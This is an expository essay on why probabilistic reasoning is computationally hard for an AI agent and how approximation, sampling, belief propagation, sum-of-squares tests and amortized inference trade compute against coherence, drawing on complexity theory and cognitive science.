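Cognitive scientists who suggest that the brain reasons with probabilities have a similar problem. Exact reasoning would take too long, so many of them say that the brain approximates it. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij reply in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that approximation alone doesn't guarantee that a problem becomes manageable. Their example is finding the most probable explanation, which is the most probable combination of true and false values for several hypotheses, given the evidence. This is NP-hard, and so is finding a combination that is nearly as probable as the best one, or one whose probability is above a fixed threshold, such as 1%.

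Kwisthout and colleagues accept that approximate methods may run fast and give good answers in practice, but say they do so only on inputs for which the task is manageable. Jaakkola and Jordan argue that exact and approximate inference can both be NP-hard without being equally hard, and point out that engineers get good approximate answers to problems about fluids that they cannot solve exactly.

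These two positions are compatible. In the medical network, sums over many diseases average out to something predictable, and the variational method relies on this. Whether approximation helps an AI depends on whether its own beliefs have similar features.

Computer scientists know some features that are sufficient to make probabilistic inference manageable. According to Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, exact inference becomes manageable if the network's treewidth is limited and each variable has only a few possible values, but researchers know less about what makes approximation manageable. Ge, Juba and Nilsson (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes*, instead limit the algebraic complexity of the proofs that an agent may use.

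An agent can sometimes split a difficult problem into several easy ones. The simulation methods that Dagum and Horvitz studied can become extremely slow because of one variable that depends strongly on others. If only two binary variables influence it, the agent can solve the problem separately for each of the four combinations of their values, and none of these versions has this difficulty. The agent then averages the answers, weighting each by the probability of its combination. This works well if a few variables cause most of the difficulty, but fixing 50 variables creates 2⁵⁰ versions to solve.

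Limited treewidth doesn't explain why solvers do so well. According to *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (2021), many industrial problems are easy despite having large treewidth, and treewidth alone poorly predicts how long a solver takes. *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about problems from hardware and software verification.

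Another possible explanation is community structure, meaning that a problem's variables form clusters with few links between them. Industrial problems have much more of it than random ones, and solvers tend to be faster on problems that have it. But *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) proves that satisfiability is still NP-hard for problems with good community structure. A more elaborate measure, based on clusters within clusters, predicts solving time better, but the proofs that connect it to solving time need unrealistic assumptions. An AI therefore has no reliable way to measure in advance how hard it will be to keep its beliefs coherent, and may have to run a solver to find out.

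### Problems chosen to be hard

Cryptographers need problems that are hard in almost every case, because a code that is hard to break only in the worst case is useless. RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on the difficulty of factoring. The owner of a key multiplies two large secret prime numbers, chosen at random, and publishes the product, typically 2,048 binary digits long, as part of the public key. Anyone who can work out the two primes can read the owner's messages.

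An AI that knows the public key has enough information to determine the two primes, because only one pair of primes multiplies to give the product in the key. Consider the statement that the smaller prime ends in 7. Arithmetic settles whether this is true, so a coherent agent must have a credence of either 0 or 1. Without further calculation, though, a credence of about 0.25 seems sensible, because large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. The AI can become coherent about this one digit only by learning something about the factors that nobody knows how to calculate in a reasonable time.

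We can write the problem of factoring a number into two large primes as a satisfiability problem. The unknowns are the binary digits of the primes, and the conditions describe long multiplication. Multiplying two numbers of 1,024 binary digits involves 1,048,576 products of single digits, and adding them up brings the total to a few million variables. Solvers routinely handle industrial problems of this size, but no publicly known method could solve this one on today's computers in any useful time. A large enough quantum computer could factor the number quickly, though cryptographers have designed other systems to resist quantum computers.

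More compute doesn't help the AI catch up, because the owner of the key also has cheaper compute. Doubling the length of the primes makes the owner's long multiplication take about four times as many steps, but makes factoring the product vastly harder. If everyone's computers become a million times faster, owners can use longer keys and be safer than before. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, though, and a new method could suddenly make it easy.

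An AI might also learn the primes without calculating them. Gwern points out that the US National Security Agency gets around encryption by stealing private keys, intercepting computers in the mail and exploiting faulty software, so the difficulty of factoring is often one of the least important influences on a system's security. Such methods work only if somebody has the answer and fails to protect it.

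The AI need not lose much money from its incoherence about the primes. The owner of the key could buy a ticket from it on the correct last digit for 25 cents and be certain of winning a dollar, but the AI can avoid this loss by refusing to bet on the factors with anyone who might know them. Removing the incoherence would take an enormous amount of computation, and keeping it loses the AI almost nothing, so the AI should tolerate it.

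### Everyday beliefs

An AI that manages deliveries or answers questions about a contract rarely needs to factor a large number. Most of its beliefs are probably more like the industrial problems, since things people design, such as timetables and software, tend to have parts with limited connections between them. But this argument rests on resemblance, because the measurements come from circuits, software, random problems and a medical network, not from the beliefs of an AI.

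The industrial evidence may also be biased towards easy problems. Engineers who expect a solver to fail on a problem may simplify it first, or never write it down as a satisfiability problem at all. An AI that has to act in the world can't always choose its problems this way.

The medical evidence is biased in the opposite direction because the conference cases were selected for difficulty. Jaakkola and Jordan mention that Quickscore could efficiently solve an earlier set of cases in which the patients had only a few diseases. Even on the computers of the 1990s, an AI could therefore give exact probabilities for many ordinary patients and would need approximations mainly for patients with dozens of positive findings. A wrong diagnosis may also be most dangerous for these patients, in which case the tolerance loss would be highest where the maintenance cost is highest.

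## What inconsistency does approximate inference leave, and what does more compute remove?

Approximate methods, like the one Jaakkola and Jordan used for medical diagnosis, often give credences close to the correct ones. But credences that are each nearly correct can still be inconsistent with one another, and someone can exploit the inconsistency for profit without knowing any medicine. Some of the inconsistency comes from random sampling, and more compute steadily shrinks that part. The rest comes from methods that make beliefs agree only within small groups. More compute removes this part only if the agent uses it to check larger groups, and the compute required grows quickly with group size.

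### Separate samples

Suppose the shipping firm runs 100 simulations of next month to estimate the probability of a port strike, then another 100 to estimate the probability of no strike. If the true probability is 0.5, each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.05, and their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.07. The sum differs from 1 by about 0.056 on average, so an exploiter can make a sure profit averaging about 5.6 cents on each pair of tickets.

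With 10,000 simulations for each question, the standard deviation of the sum falls to about 0.007 and the profit to about half a cent. A hundred times more compute therefore removes nine tenths of the incoherence, however many variables the model has. Exact inference gains much less from the same increase when the treewidth is high. But the firm must be able to simulate the situation it is asking about. If it has to condition on rare evidence, it will throw away most of its simulations, as in the dinner example.

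People may judge probabilities in a similar way. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) proposes that people remember or imagine a few examples and draw a new set for each question. It cites Jacob Bernoulli's estimate that it takes more than 25,000 samples for the odds to be at least 1,000 to 1 that an estimate is within 0.02 of the truth. A modern calculation gives about 6,800, which is still far more examples than anyone remembers or imagines before answering a question.

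With so few examples, simple counting gives extreme answers. Zhu and colleagues describe someone at a fair who can recall only one throw at a coconut, which hit it and knocked it off its stick. Counting gives a probability of 1 for hitting the coconut, 1 for hitting it and knocking it off, and 0 for hitting it without knocking it off. These answers are coherent but overconfident. A more cautious person might add one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no" to the count for each question. The answers become 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which are more sensible but incoherent, because the last two should add up to the first. Zhu and colleagues think accuracy matters more than coherence here, because someone who draws a new sample for every question would be incoherent anyway.

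Coherence and accuracy can also improve together. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* reports a positive relationship between the two in people's estimates and reproduces it with the Bayesian sampler model. Earlier work had generally not found this relationship.

### Errors that more samples don't remove

*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) attributes the same biases to random noise that makes people sometimes misread their own samples. Suppose an agent misreads 5% of its samples, counting a "yes" as a "no" or the reverse. If three outcomes are equally likely, it will give each an average probability of 0.35 instead of 0.333, so the three will add up to 1.05 on average. If there are only two outcomes, the errors cancel and the average sum is 1. Human judgments fit this pattern. The sums of people's estimates for two complementary events scatter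 around 1, while estimates for larger sets of exclusive events add up to more than 1, and the excess grows with the size of the set.

With 18 samples for each question, an agent that adds one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no" will give each of the three outcomes the same average, 0.35, as the agent that misreads 5% of its samples. More compute reduces only the inconsistency caused by the imaginary examples. With 1,800 samples for each question, that agent's average sum falls to 1.0006, while the agent that misreads samples will still have an average sum of 1.05, however many it draws.

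*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) considers both theories as explanations for incoherence in language models. A later experiment suggests that sampling noise is a small part of the problem in at least one commercial system. Li, He and Li (*Beyond Calibration*, 2026) tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. For each of 160 items, they asked separately whether each of three possible labels applied (for example, that one sentence contradicts another) and whether it did not. Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation should sum to 1, but the sum was off by 0.064 on average.

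Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice to see how much its answers varied. The coherence violations were about five times as large as this variation would produce, so averaging many repeated answers would leave most of the incoherence in place. Jev also gave too much probability to statements about single labels, and its probabilities for an item's three labels added up to 1.14 on average. Someone who sold Jev a ticket on each label, paying $1 if that label was correct, would collect an average of $1.14 and pay out exactly $1.

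They also tested Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available language model, by reading the probability it gave to "yes" as its next word. This method draws no samples, yet the probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to a total that differed from 1 by an average of 0.293. In 196 of 480 pairs, the model rejected both the statement and its negation.

### One shared sample

An agent can avoid this incoherence by answering every question from the same sample, like the agent that took all its credences from 1,000 random worlds. If the firm runs 10,000 simulations once and keeps the results, its answers will always be coherent. Storing whether each of 1,000 statements is true in each simulation takes 10 million bits, a little over a megabyte. This also takes less compute than running new simulations for each question.

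However, the sample may be unrepresentative, and then all the credences will be wrong together. If strikes happen to be too common in the 10,000 simulations, the firm will overestimate the probability of both late cargo and paying a penalty. Rare events are a bigger problem. An event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in the sample, and the firm will then give it a credence of 0. The firm would insure a $100 million ship against this event for a dollar, although a fair premium would be $1,000.

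The firm can hedge without becoming incoherent. In the coconut example, a throw can miss, hit the coconut but leave it on its stick, or knock it off. Adding one imaginary throw of each kind to the real one gives a probability of 3/4 for a hit, 1/2 for knocking the coconut off and 1/4 for hitting it without knocking it off. The last two probabilities now add up to the first. With many statements there are too many kinds of outcome to list, but a weighted average of two coherent sets of credences is also coherent, so the firm could give 99% of the weight to its simulations and 1% to a crude but coherent model that includes rare events. The incoherence that Zhu and colleagues accept comes from correcting the answer to each question separately.

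### Beliefs that agree only with their neighbours

Belief propagation, which Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, passes messages along the links of a network instead of drawing random samples. Each message is a few numbers that summarize the evidence on one side of a link, and the method repeatedly updates each message using the ones that feed into it. If the firm learns that it has paid a penalty, the messages first raise its credence in late cargo and then its credence in a strike.

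On a network without loops, belief propagation gives exact answers in at most as many rounds as there are links in the longest path. On a network with loops, evidence can travel around a loop back to where it started, and the method counts it again as new. According to *Accuracy Bounds for Belief Propagation* (2012), the messages may then never settle, or may settle in several different ways, none of them correct, but the answers are often reasonable in practice.

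*Loopy Belief Propagation in Bayesian Networks* (Ajroud, Omri and colleagues, 2012) describes tests of loopy belief propagation by Kevin Murphy, Yair Weiss and Michael Jordan on four networks. The method converged in three of them and usually gave good approximations. In the fourth, the QMR-DT medical network, it switched back and forth between two sets of beliefs. Making the messages change more gradually could reduce the switching, but some of the resulting beliefs were quite inaccurate.

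Belief propagation also fails on random satisfiability problems near the point where they become hard. Windows on Theory's *A different type of pseudo* (2015) explains that, with three variables in each condition, the method correctly predicts the number of solutions up to about 3.86 conditions per variable. But it predicts solutions exist up to 4.67, well past the critical point.

Even when belief propagation settles, its beliefs may be incoherent. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal have quarrelled. For each pair, the host's model gives nine times as much weight to exactly one of them coming to dinner as to both or neither coming. Belief propagation gives each guest a probability of 0.5 of coming and each pair a probability of 0.9 of differing, meaning that one comes and the other doesn't. For Ann and Ben, the full table is:

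- Only Ann comes: 0.45
- Only Ben comes: 0.45
- Both come: 0.05
- Neither comes: 0.05

The tables for the other pairs look the same, and all three give each guest a 0.5 probability of coming, so a check of any two tables finds nothing wrong. But each of the three guests can only come or stay away, so at least two must do the same thing, and at most two of the three pairs can differ. The host's three credences that a pair will differ add up to 2.7. For each pair, an exploiter can sell the host a 90-cent ticket that pays $1 if the two guests differ. He collects $2.70 and pays out at most $2, so the host loses at least 70 cents.

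Exact computation on the host's own model gives each pair a probability of 0.664 of differing, for a sum of 1.99, so the model doesn't imply these credences. Belief propagation errs because it misses how the three pairs constrain each other. *Understanding the Behavior of Belief Propagation* (2022) has a similar example, in which two pairs tend to agree and one tends to differ. Belief propagation always settles on the same answer there, but no probability distribution fits that answer. Running it for longer can't help, because the messages have stopped changing.

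*Learning unbelievable marginal probabilities* (2011) notes that the beliefs the method settles on, called pseudomarginals, are guaranteed to be locally consistent but may not be the marginals of any single distribution. Local consistency is enough for coherence if the network has no loops. For networks with loops, *Loop Calculus for Non-Binary Alphabets using Concepts from Information Geometry* (2013) lists only a few known cases where it is enough.

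One exception is assigning workers to jobs, with one worker for each job. An agent's credences about who gets which job are coherent if they add up to 1 for each worker and for each job. The rule fails when people are paired within a single group. Suppose six tennis players are split into two groups of three, and the agent is certain that everyone will play someone in their own group. If it gives each match within a group a probability of 0.5, the credences for every player add up to 1. But three people can't be split into pairs, so the credences are incoherent.

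### Buying coherence one level at a time

An agent can find more of these errors by checking larger groups of variables. At level 2 it keeps a probability table for every pair and makes sure that overlapping tables agree. At level 3 it does the same for every group of three, and so on. *Semialgebraic Proofs and Efficient Algorithm Design* calls these tables "locally consistent distributions" and discusses them as part of the Sherali-Adams hierarchy.

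Level 2 is very weak for the three guests. *MAP estimation via agreement on (hyper)trees* gives tables in which each variable is true with probability 0.5 and every pair is certain to differ. The tables agree with each other, but the three credences that a pair differs add up to 3, and the true limit is 2. Level 3 rules this out, because no table covering all three guests can make more than two pairs differ.

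The cost rises quickly with each level, because there are more groups and each table is twice as large. For 1,000 variables, the agent needs to store:

| Variables in each group | Numbers to store | Memory at 4 bytes per number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 million | 8 megabytes |
| 3 | 1.3 billion | 5.3 gigabytes |
| 4 | 660 billion | 2.7 terabytes |

Each of these steps up a level needs 500 to 700 times more memory, so a thousand times more compute is enough for about one more level. If the agent used the extra compute to cover more variables instead, it could cover about 32 times as many at level 2, but fewer than six times as many at level 4. Guaranteeing full coherence could require a single table covering all 1,000 variables.

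The sum-of-squares method can detect more incoherence in the same pairwise tables by using the fact that a square is never negative. Suppose each guest is assigned +1 for coming and −1 for staying away. The product of two guests' numbers is −1 if they differ and +1 if they don't, so if each pair differs with probability 0.9, each product averages −0.8. The square of the sum of the three guests' numbers equals 3 plus twice the sum of the three products, so its average is 3 − 4.8 = −1.8. A square can't have a negative average, so the credences must be incoherent.

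This test is called degree 2 because it squares a simple sum. It only requires the square to be at least 0, which allows the three credences to add up to at most 2.25. But the sum of three odd numbers can't be 0, so the square must be at least 1, which gives the true limit of 2. An agent that gave each pair a probability of 0.75 would pass the degree-2 test and still lose at least 25 cents to an exploiter. A degree-4 test, which also squares expressions that contain products of two guests' numbers, gives the exact limit.

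The degree-2 test does better with more guests. If 1,000 guests have all quarrelled with each other, level 2 allows all 499,500 pairs to differ, while the degree-2 test allows 250,000, the true maximum, which is reached when half the guests come. Checking a single table of average products covers every weighted sum of the guests' numbers. For 1,000 guests, this takes less than a billion steps, or about a second on an ordinary computer. Repairing credences that fail the test takes longer.

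Barak and Steurer (2014) explain in *Sum-of-Squares Proofs and the Quest toward Optimal Algorithms* how the tests extend to any degree. With n variables, the computation takes time roughly equal to n raised to a power proportional to the degree. The limits never loosen as the degree rises, and for yes-or-no variables they are exact at degree 2n, but the computation at that degree is comparable to listing all the worlds.

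Higher degrees may add little before that point. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson proved that, for any network of pairs, the degree-2 limit on the number that differ is at most about 14% above the true maximum. According to Barak and Steurer, if the unproved Unique Games Conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee a better limit in every case, and degree 10 wouldn't be significantly better than degree 2. An agent would then get most of the available coherence from a test that takes fairly little compute, but would need an enormous amount to guarantee the rest.

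Barak and Steurer doubt the conjecture enough to look for ways to refute it, and describe problems for which higher degrees do help, such as finding a vector with few non-zero entries hidden in a random space. The approach is still in use, and *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) credits it with many of the best results in algorithmic statistics.

### Beliefs of a reasoner with limited compute

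Credences that pass the tests of a given degree come from what Barak and Steurer call a pseudo-distribution. It behaves like a probability distribution on simple questions, but it may give some worlds negative probabilities. For the three guests, an agent that believes each pair differs with probability 0.75 can give 3/16 to each of the six worlds in which two pairs differ, and −1/16 to each of the two worlds in which all three guests do the same thing. The total is 1, and the credences pass every degree-2 test.

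Barak and Steurer show that, under mild conditions, either there is a proof of a given degree that a set of constraints is contradictory, or there is a pseudo-distribution of that degree that satisfies them all. A reasoner limited to proofs of that degree can therefore always find credences that look coherent to it, unless it can prove that its constraints are impossible.

Boaz Barak suggests that we can treat these as the beliefs of a reasoner with limited compute. This would make sense of an AI that has a credence of 0.25 that the smaller prime in an RSA key ends in 7. Barak, in *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique*, uses the example of a network of n people that contains a hidden group of k people who all know each other. Anyone with unlimited time could work out exactly who is in the group. A reasoner with little time might start by giving each person a probability of k/n,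 then raise it for people with more acquaintances than average, and set it to 0 for anyone who knows too few people to belong. He would require such beliefs to meet several conditions:

- They respect whatever the reasoner can quickly prove.
- The estimate for the sum of two quantities equals the sum of their estimates.
- They are right on average over the problems the reasoner expects to meet.
- The reasoner can compute them quickly.

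*Proofs, beliefs, and algorithms through the lens of sum-of-squares* (Barak and Steurer, 2016) describes an algorithm that starts with the same credence for every person in the network. With more computing time, it makes its credences consistent with more powerful proofs until they converge on the hidden group, even though it gets no new information about the network.

A reasoner can also hold such beliefs about something that doesn't exist. If the network has no hidden group, a reasoner without enough time to find this out will still have credences about who belongs to one. Barak compares this to estimating the probability that a unicorn has blue eyes. He and five co-authors constructed such beliefs for random networks and showed that they pass low-degree sum-of-squares tests, so a reasoner limited to those tests can't tell that the beliefs are incoherent.

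Sum-of-squares proofs can underestimate what a reasoner can work out in a limited time. Suppose a host sets a list of conditions, each requiring that either an odd or an even number of three named guests come. A reasoner can quickly check whether the list is consistent by eliminating one guest at a time, as in school algebra. But Dima Grigoriev proved in 2001 that, for some inconsistent lists, a sum-of-squares proof of the inconsistency needs a degree that grows in proportion to the number of guests. An AI that combined several methods of reasoning could therefore be coherent where this theory predicts incoherence. Barak writes that a fuller theory is "still waiting to be discovered".

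### Fast inference and its limits

Ge and colleagues use sum-of-squares proofs to reason quickly about a world with an unlimited number of objects. In their example, an agent knows that two people in a love triangle have at least a 75% chance of going to war with each other, and that Antony and Cleopatra are in a love triangle with everyone else. It can conclude that Antony has at least a 75% chance of being at war with Octavian. A rule that mentions three people applies equally to any three unnamed people, so the agent can reason about three stand-ins instead of everyone in the world. If the degree of the proofs and the number of variables in each rule are fixed, the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of named objects and rules. In *Polynomial-time probabilistic reasoning with partial observations via implicit learning in probability logics*, Juba (2018) had earlier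 proposed using the same kind of restricted proof to reason from incomplete data.

The method gives the agent a range for each probability, but credences that each fall within their range can still be inconsistent with one another. If the agent knows only that each of the three guests has a 0.5 probability of coming, the probability that exactly one of any two guests comes can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent can therefore assign 0.9 to any one pair, but not to all three pairs. It can avoid such inconsistencies by adding each credence it adopts as a constraint before computing the next range. Its credences will then contain no inconsistency that a proof of the chosen degree could detect.

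Ge and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can't know in advance what degree it will need. Their method also can't represent that two events are independent. If strikes at two ports have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 and are independent, the probability of both is 0.3. Without using their independence, the agent can only conclude that this probability is between 0.1 and 0.5.

Another approach is to use a model that always gives exact answers quickly. A probabilistic circuit builds a distribution out of sums and products. A product combines separate groups of variables, and a sum takes a weighted average of alternatives. The host could describe the three guests with a circuit that averages six products, one for each world in which two pairs differ. To find the probability that Ann comes, the host sets every term for the other guests to 1 and evaluates the circuit once, which gives 0.5. If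 the circuit has the right structure, answering such a question takes time proportional to the circuit's size. The answers are coherent, as they are with exact inference in a Bayesian network.

The difficulty is fitting the circuit to what the agent knows. Leland and Choi (2025), in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits*, proved that this is NP-hard even if the agent tolerates large errors. To see why, take any list of dinner conditions and consider a distribution in which these worlds are equally likely:

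- one world for each acceptable guest list, in which the dinner takes place
- one more world, in which the host cancels the dinner

The dinner has probability 0 if no list is acceptable, and at least one half if at least one list is. These cases can be distinguished using a model whose credences are all within a quarter of the true values, so a fast way to build such a model would also solve satisfiability quickly. The result applies to any model, circuit or not, that can quickly compute the probability of any combination of values for some of its variables.

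With more compute, an agent can use a larger circuit, which can fit its knowledge better, but some extra abilities require far more compute. For example, certain circuits can also quickly find the most probable combination of values for all the variables, which is useful for diagnosis. Leland and Choi constructed distributions that a small ordinary circuit can represent exactly, but a circuit with this ability must be exponentially larger to represent them, even if a small error is acceptable.

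A model that fits well overall may also make large errors about rare events. Leland and Choi showed that a model can be within any chosen distance of the true distribution and still underestimate the probability of some outcomes by an arbitrarily large factor.

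## Can the cost be paid once, during training?

Jaakkola and Jordan's program fitted its approximation from scratch for every patient, so the thousandth patient with the same symptoms took as long as the first. An experienced doctor would recognize the pattern. Engineers can give an AI a similar ability by training a neural network on many cases until it gives approximate answers directly. Computer scientists call this amortized inference, after the accounting practice of spreading the cost of an asset over the years of its use. Most of the compute goes into training, and each later question takes little.

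Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, applied this idea to Bayesian networks by learning them in reverse. A medical network, for example, runs from diseases to findings. Reversing it lets an agent start from the findings it has observed and quickly reach a diagnosis.

### How a network learns to infer

Suppose that in a doctor's model, 10% of patients have flu, and 80% of patients with flu and 5% of other patients have a fever. Then 8% of patients have both flu and a fever, and 4.5% have a fever without flu. The probability of flu given a fever is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045) = 0.64. The sum in the denominator has two terms with one disease, but 2⁶⁰⁰ terms with 600 diseases.

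The evidence lower bound, or ELBO, scores a proposed answer without computing this sum. If q is the proposed probability that a patient with a fever has flu, the score is:

ELBO = q × ln(0.08 / q) + (1 − q) × ln(0.045 / (1 − q))

A proposal of 0.5 scores −2.120. The correct answer, 0.64, gets the highest possible score, −2.079. The highest score always equals the logarithm of the probability of the evidence, in this case ln 0.125. The difference of 0.041 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the proposed answer is from the correct one. With many diseases, an agent can estimate the score by sampling a few combinations of diseases from its proposed answer. For each one, it only needs the probability of that combination together with the findings, which is a simple product.

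Training a network to give high-scoring answers takes four steps, repeated over many patients:

1. Feed a patient's findings into the network.
2. Read off the network's proposed probabilities for the diseases.
3. Estimate the score of this proposal.
4. Adjust the network's weights slightly in the direction that would have raised the score.

After training, one pass through the network gives an answer for any patient, including those with combinations of findings that never came up in training.

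This procedure doesn't force the answers for different patients to be consistent with each other. Suppose the trained network gives a 0.70 probability of flu for patients with a fever and 0.03 for patients without one. Both answers are close to the correct values of 0.64 and 0.023. Before taking a patient's temperature, the doctor has a credence of 0.10 in flu and expects a fever with probability 0.125. If she uses the network's answers, her average credence after taking it will be 0.125 × 0.70 + 0.875 × 0.03, or about 0.114. A coherent agent's credence must equal the average credence it expects to have after looking, so she is incoherent.

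### Two sources of error

A network's answer can fall short for two reasons. First, the answer may have to take a form that is too simple. A form that treats every guest's decision as independent, for example, can't represent a dinner to which exactly one of Ann and Ben will come. The approximation gap is how far the best answer in that form falls short. Second, the network may fail to find that best answer, because the same weights have to serve every question. The additional shortfall is the amortization gap.

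Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured both gaps. A variational autoencoder learns a model of some data, such as images, together with an inference network for that model. Here the model explained each image by 50 hidden numbers, and the inference network estimated those numbers from the image. To find the best answer for an image, Cremer and colleagues optimized the answer for that image alone until its score stopped improving. They then compared it with the network's answer. The simplest form of answer, which treats the hidden numbers as independent, gave these average gaps, on the same scale as the 0.041 above:

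| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Items of clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Simplified colour photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 |

The photographs contain about four times as much information as the digits, but the total error was about 19 times as large. The amortization gap grew fastest, so the harder the images were, the more of the error came from using one network for all of them. (Optimizing separately for each image takes so much compute that the figures for photographs come from only 100 images.)

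A more flexible form of answer reduced the approximation gap for photographs to 1.60, but the amortization gap was 42.12. When Cremer and colleagues widened the inference network's layers from 200 units to 500, making it about three times as large, the amortization gap fell from 1.34 to 1.11 for digits and from 4.22 to 3.09 for clothing.

However, a larger network can fit its training examples too closely. On images of clothing not used in training, the larger network gave worse answers than a smaller one with a more flexible form of answer, although the two models of the images were about equally good. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues for restricting the inference network, because one that is too expressive generalizes badly and can also harm the model.

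Training also changed the model to suit the inference. When Cremer and colleagues trained it to approximate the answers as if the hidden numbers were independent, the numbers became closer to independent in the correct answers too. If an agent is trained this way, its beliefs become easier to compute partly because its model of the world changes. The new model may be less accurate, and *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (2019) warns that a large amortization gap can pull the model further from the one that best fits the data.

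### When training pays for itself

If training costs T, answering a question from scratch costs c and answering it with the trained network costs a, training pays for itself after T / (c − a) questions. Suppose training costs $10 million, an answer from scratch costs 1 cent and an answer from the network costs a hundredth of a cent. The network saves 0.99 cents per question, so it breaks even after about 1.01 billion questions. An AI that answers 10 million questions a day breaks even in 101 days. If its knowledge changes so quickly that it needs retraining every month, it will answer only 300 million questions between training runs and never break even.

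Cheaper compute doesn't change the break-even point of 1.01 billion questions. If the price of compute halves, training costs fall to $5 million, but the saving per question also halves, to 0.495 cents.

Cheaper compute can even make training less worthwhile once we include the tolerance loss. Suppose the network's answers are worse than answers computed from scratch, losing the agent an extra 0.5 cents per question on average. The net saving falls from 0.99 cents to 0.49 cents, and the break-even point rises to about 2 billion questions. If the price of compute then halves while the stakes stay the same, the network saves 0.495 cents of compute per question but loses 0.5 cents through its errors, so training never pays for itself. The agent could use the cheaper compute for a larger network that makes smaller errors.

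An AI could also combine the two methods by starting with the network's answer and then improving it for the case at hand, as *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes. A hospital could accept the network's first answer for a patient with a cold and run the extra computation when someone's life is at risk.

### Common and rare questions

People also seem to reuse earlier reasoning. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, told 146 people about a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. The general at the top defects with probability 0.5. Every other officer defects with probability 0.7 if their superior defects and 0.3 otherwise. One question was about a middle-ranking officer, given what his two subordinates had done. A harder question was about the general, given what those subordinates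 and a second middle-ranking officer had done.

The answer to the easier question helps answer the harder one. If both subordinates defect, the probability that their superior defected is 0.84. If the other middle-ranking officer defects as well, the probability that the general defected is 0.80. Someone who misjudges the first probability as 0.95 and uses it to calculate the second will get 0.83.

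Half of the participants saw the easier question first, and their answers to it predicted their answers to the harder one, with a correlation of 0.28. Those who saw the harder question first showed no significant correlation. Neither group showed the effect on a similar question that didn't build on an earlier one. In a second experiment, people answered the harder question faster, compared with a similar question, if they had already answered the easier one. The correlation is modest, but it suggests that people carry over their mistakes along with their results. This can help coherence, because two answers built on the same mistake at least agree with each other.

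No agent can store every result. Gershman and Goodman point out that doing so could take too much memory, and suggest that an agent should prioritize storing the answers it needs often.

*A theory of learning to infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the brain has something like an inference network with limited capacity. Training minimizes the network's average error over the questions it receives, so it becomes more accurate on common questions than on rare ones. If 99% of questions are of a common kind, reducing the average error on them by 0.01 lowers the overall average as much as reducing the average error on the rare ones by 0.99.

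Dasgupta and colleagues use this to explain two apparently opposite mistakes. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people read a description of a man called Jack and estimated the probability that he was an engineer. Some were told that he came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and others that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. The average answers differed by only about five percentage points, but a coherent person who answered 50% for the first group should answer about 84% for the second. In other experiments, people changed their initial probabilities too little when they got new evidence. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that which mistake someone makes depends on the questions they are used to, and they found that they could produce either one by changing the mix of questions.

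An AI with a limited inference network would have the same weakness. If its training rarely included cases where the initial probabilities mattered, it could learn to ignore them. Its average error would be small as long as the mix of questions stayed the same, but an exploiter who could choose the questions would ask the rare ones.

### What training cannot store

Complexity theorists study an idealized form of training called advice. A method receives extra information that may have taken any amount of time to prepare, and that can depend on the size of the problem but not on the particular problem. A trained network's weights are advice in this sense, since engineers compute them in advance and use them for every question.

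With unlimited advice, a method could look up every answer in a table, but the table quickly becomes too large to store. For a host with 10 guests, there are 960 possible conditions that name three different guests, and about 10²⁸⁹ possible lists of such conditions. Working out the answer directly is much easier, because there are only 1,024 guest lists to check.

So the interesting case is advice of limited length. The class P/poly contains the problems that a fast method can solve with advice whose length grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Chandrasekaran and colleagues write that computer scientists believe P/poly doesn't contain all of NP as firmly as they believe P and NP are different.

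In 1980, Richard Karp and Richard Lipton gave the main reason for this belief. Their theorem concerns the polynomial hierarchy, a series of levels of increasingly complicated questions. The bottom level includes questions like "Is there a guest list that meets the conditions?" The next level includes questions like "For every possible set of cancellations, is there a guest list that meets the conditions?" Each further level adds another alternation between "for every" and "there is". Most computer scientists believe that every level contains problems that the levels below don't. Karp and Lipton proved that if advice of limited length were enough for all of NP, the hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

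The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose a small network could always tell whether an acceptable guest list exists. We could use it to find one by settling one guest at a time, as in Dagum and Luby's proof. We can then check the finished list against the conditions, so we don't need to trust the network.
2. The question about cancellations now has an equivalent form: "Is there a network that finds an acceptable guest list for every possible set of cancellations?" The "for every" and the "there is" have changed places. Making the same exchange in longer questions lets us merge neighbouring parts of the same kind, until only two parts are left.

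Checking credences for coherence is NP-complete, so the theorem applies to it. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no series of networks whose size and running time grow only polynomially can detect every incoherence, however much compute is used to train them.

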